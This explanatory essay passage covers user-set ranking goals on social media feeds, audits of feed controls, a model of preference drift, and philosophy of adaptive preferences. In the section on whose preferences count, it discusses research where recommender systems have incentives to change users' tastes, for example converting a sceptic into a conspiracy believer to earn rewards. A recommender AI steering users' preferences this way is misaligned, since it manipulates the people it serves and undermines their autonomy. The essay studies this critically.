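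European law gives users only some control over how their feeds are ranked. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the platforms it covers to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. As Trattner notes, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

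### How much people use the controls, and what they change

The large platforms don't seem to have published how many people set these controls or how often they change them. DiResta and Kramer report more than 60,000 daily users for MySky, but that figure includes people who never move a slider and so get the ranking goal its designers chose.

The small studies offer the best clues about users' habits. PILOT's participants mostly reacted to posts as they read, then opened their stored preferences later to check or correct them. Some liked being able to hide the controls. Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people had trouble finding feed settings. In June 2026 Instagram was testing new ways to reach its controls, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026), but the tests did not address some of users' biggest requests.

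Outsiders know just as little about whether the commercial controls work. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook and identified nine common types. He found that the controls vary widely and are quite limited, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. He also wrote that little is known about how they alter feeds.

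Auditors could test whether asking for less of a topic works by using pairs of automated accounts with identical histories. One account in each pair would make the request, and then both would occasionally watch videos about the topic. This would be better than comparing a user's feed before and after a request, which would be misleading because people are most likely to ask for less of a topic when their feed is unusually full of it, so its share would probably fall anyway. If the request cut the topic from 20% of recommendations to 10%, auditors would need about 200 independent recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recommendations to the same account aren't independent, so it would be better to collect a few from each of many accounts. Repeating the measurement for several weeks would also show whether the topic comes back.

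No published study seems to have measured content drift under user-set goals over months. The Bonsai study lasted several weeks but had only 15 participants, and the value experiments tested whether people could recognise a new ranking, not how it developed over time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, but researchers rather than users chose the rankings. MySky may now have enough users for such a study. Its designers could randomly assign new users' starting settings, then compare their feeds and their choices from a fixed menu six months later.

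## When a user-set goal stops drift and when it does not

Until a study follows user-set goals for months, a simple model can show what their success would depend on. The model below is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers don't describe any real feed.

### A model of taste and goal

Content lies on a line whose centre is 0. The user's taste is at u and their stated goal is at g. A share α of the feed follows the goal and the rest follows engagement. Engagement ranking serves items at c times the user's current taste, so if c is above 1, these items are more extreme than the user's taste. The average position of the feed is then

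content = αg + (1 − α)cu

At each step, taste moves a fraction a of the way toward the content, as in Curmei and colleagues' model of mere exposure. The user also revises the goal a fraction r of the way toward their current taste:

next u = u + a(content − u)

next g = g + r(u − g)

(In the ranking formula for stated goals, a was the weight on engagement. Here it is the speed at which taste changes.)

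If the user sets no goal, α is 0 and each step multiplies taste by 1 + a(c − 1). If c is 1.25 and a is 0.1, taste moves 2.5% further from the centre at each step, and its distance doubles in about 28 steps.

Now suppose the user sets a goal and never changes it, so r is 0. Putting the content into the rule for taste gives

next u = [1 − a(1 − (1 − α)c)]u + aαg

This is the linear rule from the stability analysis. Taste settles if the number in square brackets is below 1, which happens when (1 − α)c is below 1. If c is 1.25, α has to be above 0.2. The resting point is αg / (1 − (1 − α)c).

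| Share of the feed that follows the goal (α) | Where taste settles | Steps to halve the distance to that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nowhere | – |
| 0.25 | 4g | 111 |
| 0.5 | 1.33g | 18 |
| 0.8 | 1.07g | 9 |
| 1 | g | 7 |

A goal with a weight of 0.25 stops the drift only once the user's taste is four times as far from the centre as the content they asked for. At that point the feed's average position matches the user's taste, so it is also four times as far from the centre as the request.

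Dean and Morgenstern similarly reward a recommender for keeping a user's taste near its starting point, which amounts to setting a fixed goal. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), the fixed point is instead a permanent "prejudice" in each simulated user, and strong prejudices lead to recommendations that agree with them.

### What happens when the user revises the goal

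If r is above 0, the goal stops moving only when it equals the user's taste. The content is then at u × [1 + (1 − α)(c − 1)], which is further from the centre than u if engagement has any weight. Taste therefore moves again and the goal follows. The only resting point is the centre itself, and it is unstable. In the long run, the growth per step is the positive solution λ of

λ² + [r + a(1 − (1 − α)c)]λ − ar(1 − α)(c − 1) = 0

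The last term is negative whenever r is above 0, α is below 1 and c is above 1. One solution is then positive and the other negative, so drift returns from almost any starting point. With a = 0.1, r = 0.01, α = 0.5 and c = 1.25, the equation becomes λ² + 0.0475λ − 0.000125 = 0, and its positive solution is λ = 0.0025. Taste then grows by 0.25% a step, a tenth of the rate with no goal, and doubles in about 278 steps.

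A short test could easily miss the difference between a fixed goal and a revised one. If taste and goal start at the same place, taste is 1.23 times as far from the centre after 30 steps with the fixed goal, and 1.24 times as far with the revised one. After 300 steps, the figures are 1.33 and 2.5.

A user who asks for a neutral feed can get an even more misleading result. Suppose their taste starts at 0.5 and their goal at 0. If they never revise the goal, their taste fades to 0. If they revise it at the rate above, their taste falls to about 0.15 after 80 steps, which looks like success. But by then the goal has moved a little toward their old taste, and the drift starts again. Their taste returns to 0.5 after about 575 steps and keeps rising.

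If engagement has no weight at all, α is 1, and taste and goal approach each other until they meet at

(r × initial taste + a × initial goal) / (a + r)

With the same rates, the initial goal has ten times the weight of the initial taste, so a taste of 0.8 and a goal of 0.2 converge at about 0.25. To get this result, a real platform would have to stop using engagement to choose candidate posts as well as to rank them.

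### Where the model applies

The model applies only to tastes fairly near the centre, because every catalogue has a most extreme item. If that item is at 1, engagement ranking can't show a user at 0.9 something 1.25 times as extreme. Drift under a revised goal would then end at 1 instead of continuing forever. People also get bored, and they revise their goals in occasional jumps instead of small regular steps. Someone who never opens the settings has a fixed goal, even if it no longer suits them.

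The conclusion also depends heavily on c being above 1. If c is 1, taste and goal meet between their starting points. If c is below 1, the ranking pulls people toward the centre, and a goal that follows taste moves with them. A keen reader of political news might gradually lose interest in it and stop asking for it, which is also a lasting change the user didn't choose. On YouTube, the bots with far-right histories got milder recommendations than the videos their human counterparts went on to watch, so c may well be below 1 for those viewers.

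A platform could estimate c by comparing the average position of engagement-ranked items with the average position of items the same users choose from a fixed menu. It should do this separately for users with mild and strong tastes, because the combined average could be below 1 even if c is above 1 for one group.

### What can go wrong with a fixed goal

The classifier that reads the user's goal is also a proxy, and engagement ranking amplifies the classifier's errors along with the goal. If a user asks for content at 0.3 and the classifier supplies content at 0.4, the user's taste settles at 0.53 instead of 0.40 when α is 0.5.

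The error matters more if the classifier learns partly from the user's viewing, as Facebook's prediction of who will click "Show more" does. Suppose a platform gives the goal a weight of 0.5, but only 30% of the goal score reflects the request and the rest reflects viewing habits. The request's real weight is then 0.15, below the 0.2 needed to stop drift, even though the settings page would show it as half of the ranking.

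Classifiers can also miss the posts they are meant to catch. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified ranking formula that adds 10 points times the probability of a share and subtracts 10 points times the probability that a post is clickbait. A clickbait post with a 30% chance of a share gains 3 points. If the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being clickbait, it loses 9 points and drops in the ranking. If a new style of headline lowers that estimate to 5%, the post loses only half a point. Classifiers for "calm" or "constructive" posts have the same weakness.

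A user may also ask for extreme content. With α at 0.5 and the most extreme item at 1, a fixed goal of 0.9 brings the user's taste to 0.95 and holds it there. This counts as a success under the definition used for stable preferences. A goal control can keep a feed close to a request, but a platform still needs separate rules about what users can request.

Finally, a user's wishes can change while the goal stays the same. Suppose someone sets a goal of 0.2 for chess because they are a beginner, then joins a club and comes to enjoy material at 0.6. With α at 0.5, the feed keeps pulling their taste back toward 0.27. The same goal that protects a user from drift caused by the feed also resists changes they made for good reasons.

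### Whose preferences should count

Several of the researchers who proposed forecasting drift from logs have since studied this problem more generally. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant must override one instruction to follow the other.

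One model represents a person by a set of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the AI system's actions can change it. In this model, a situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

The main example is Bob, who initially hates conspiracy theories. He becomes a believer when the system shows him one, and a sceptic again if it stops. He rates each conspiracy theory recommendation at −100 as a sceptic and +100 as a believer. The table shows the best policy for each choice of whose ratings to use.

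| Ratings that count | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the initial Bob | Show no conspiracy theories | Show them, even if he later stops believing |
| Those of the current Bob at each step | Show them, if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Show them |
| Those of the final Bob | Show them | Show them |

Reinforcement learning recommenders trained on clicks effectively use the user's current ratings, because each click reflects the user at that moment. Under those ratings, the first conspiracy video loses 100 points and every later one gains 100.

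Using the final ratings is worse, because the system can ignore every objection Bob had along the way. Final approval can mean little. In the model of taste and goal, a feed that stays at any single position eventually brings the user's taste there, and the user then approves of the feed completely, whether it is at 0.1 or 0.9.

Carroll and colleagues show that initial ratings, which correspond to a goal that never changes, can produce "lock-in" even though they seem safer. If Bob was a believer when the system learned his preferences and later lost interest on his own, the best policy under those ratings would be to convert him again. Asking him to renew his preferences at intervals might not help, since he would ask for more of the same if he were still a believer.

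Using a person's initial ratings does not remove the incentive to change them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though this loses 10 points per step by his later ratings. A feed could do something similar to a person who asks it to turn them into a day trader.

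Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Their most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that applied the test would often do nothing.

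Kanwal and Tran propose allowing influence within limits. One limit caps how far preferences can move at each step compared with a baseline policy, and another caps the total movement over time. The total matters more for slow drift, because growth of 0.25% a step would stay within almost any per-step limit. They also want the person to endorse the whole process at the end. Alone, this condition would have the same weakness as final approval, so it must be combined with the limits. The choice of baseline remains a matter of judgment. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor instead of no teaching at all.

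The mathematics can't show which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's intuitions about the same numbers can reverse when the story behind them changes. If the story were about chess lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe good teaching.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers discussed a related problem long before recommender systems existed. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If satisfying wants is the only aim, keeping the grapes from the fox leaves him no worse off, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification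 for withholding them.

A feed can change a user's goals by leaving things out. Someone who never sees local news may stop wanting it and then delete it from their goals. If surveyed, they would report being just as satisfied as before.

People also adjust their wants deliberately, and this often seems sensible. An injured runner may decide to take up swimming and learn to enjoy it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox and the runner differ in whether the influence on them is covert. He calls an influence covert if it can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. His examples include a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Viewers who learn about the adverts may find other reasons to want ice cream or may reject the desire, but they can't go on wanting it just because of the adverts while believing they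 decided for themselves.

By this standard, a feed threatens a user's autonomy when it shapes goals that the user would give up on learning how they came to hold them. Not all influence does this, since most people know that feeds affect them, and someone may happily say that they like horror because they have seen a lot of it. Colburn says that an independent choice requires the absence of covert influence, but leaves open whether that is enough.

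### The case for following a revised goal

People learn about themselves from what they see. Brown describes Hao, a hypothetical bisexual man who has been married to a woman since his twenties. His feed contains a lot of LGBTQ+ content, which leads him to think about and explore a part of himself he had neglected. Similarly, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify recommended more and more material with lesbian and bisexual themes. Both used the recommendations to ask a question and answered it themselves, rather than simply believing the algorithm. A system that held them to an earlier goal would have kept them from learning this about themselves.

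The earlier goal may not be more authentic either. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to be obedient to her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be free of such disobedient desires. Her considered wish to be free of them is probably less independent than her reluctance to wash the dishes, because her upbringing produced it. Users likewise set their first goals after years of influence from school, family and earlier feeds. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should determine which ones are.

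### The case for treating it as a product of the feed

A person's appraisal is hard to rely on because the feed may have changed that too. In the model of taste and goal, the user willingly makes every revision, and each one brings the goal closer to what they now enjoy, but the result is steady drift. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. So someone who idly adds a topic to their goals could become attached to it partly because they added it.

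Users can also draw the wrong conclusions about themselves from their feeds. Brown's other example is Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and reacts by limiting contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. The feed would have changed her goals even though they moved away from its content, so the direction of a change in goals is weak evidence of its cause.

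Some people resist drift by changing their behavior rather than a setting. The users in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* click less once their opinions have moved past a threshold, giving up some content to protect their innate preferences. They need a reliable sense of what those preferences were, because someone whose reference point moved along with their taste would never reach the threshold.

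A platform should probably follow a user's revised goal by default, because it can't claim to know what the user wants better than they do, and refusing could lock them into the old goal. It could still keep the old goal available and sometimes offer a week of the feed that goal would produce, so that users have recently seen the alternative when they are asked to confirm a change.

### What a designer should log

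Dean and colleagues note that research on recommenders and users has focused more on predicting and controlling effects than on monitoring them. Monitoring goals starts with the full history of each one: the user's exact words, the date, the default settings and any question that prompted the change. The question matters because, as Kanwal and Tran explain, people's stated preferences vary with wording and with whether they choose, rate or price the options. Without that record, the effect of a new settings page could look like a change in what users want.

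The designer should log how much of each recommendation's score came from the goal and how much from engagement, counting any viewing data used by the goal classifier as engagement. This gives the real value of α. The designer should also score old and new goals with the same fixed version of the classifier, since updating it could change a goal that the user hadn't touched.

A random sample of users could choose from the same fixed menu every month, to track their tastes separately from the feed. Comparing their choices with their goal histories would show whether goals follow tastes and how quickly (the rate r in the model).

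These records alone can't show that the feed caused a revision, so the designer also needs to randomly vary the weight on engagement between users with similar initial goals. If 15% of users with a high engagement weight move their goals outward within six months, compared with 10% of those with none, the feed's weight on engagement caused the extra 5 percentage points. Detecting this difference would take nearly 700 users in each group.

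Knowing that the feed caused a user's new goal still doesn't settle whether to respect it, because Hao's feed also caused his change of direction. Colburn's account suggests a further test. The platform could show some randomly chosen users how their feed had changed before they revised their goal, and the true reasons for the recommendations, then ask whether they want to keep the revision. It would ask other users the same question without showing them this information. If users who see the information return to their old goal much more often than those who don't, their revisions probably depended on not knowing it. If most keep the new goal, the platform has a much better reason to follow it, though some may keep it only because they are used to it by now.

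These logs would be sensitive, since a history like Hao's could reveal a user's sexuality before he had told anyone. Users should be able to see and delete their own logs, and the group comparisons can be made with totals alone.
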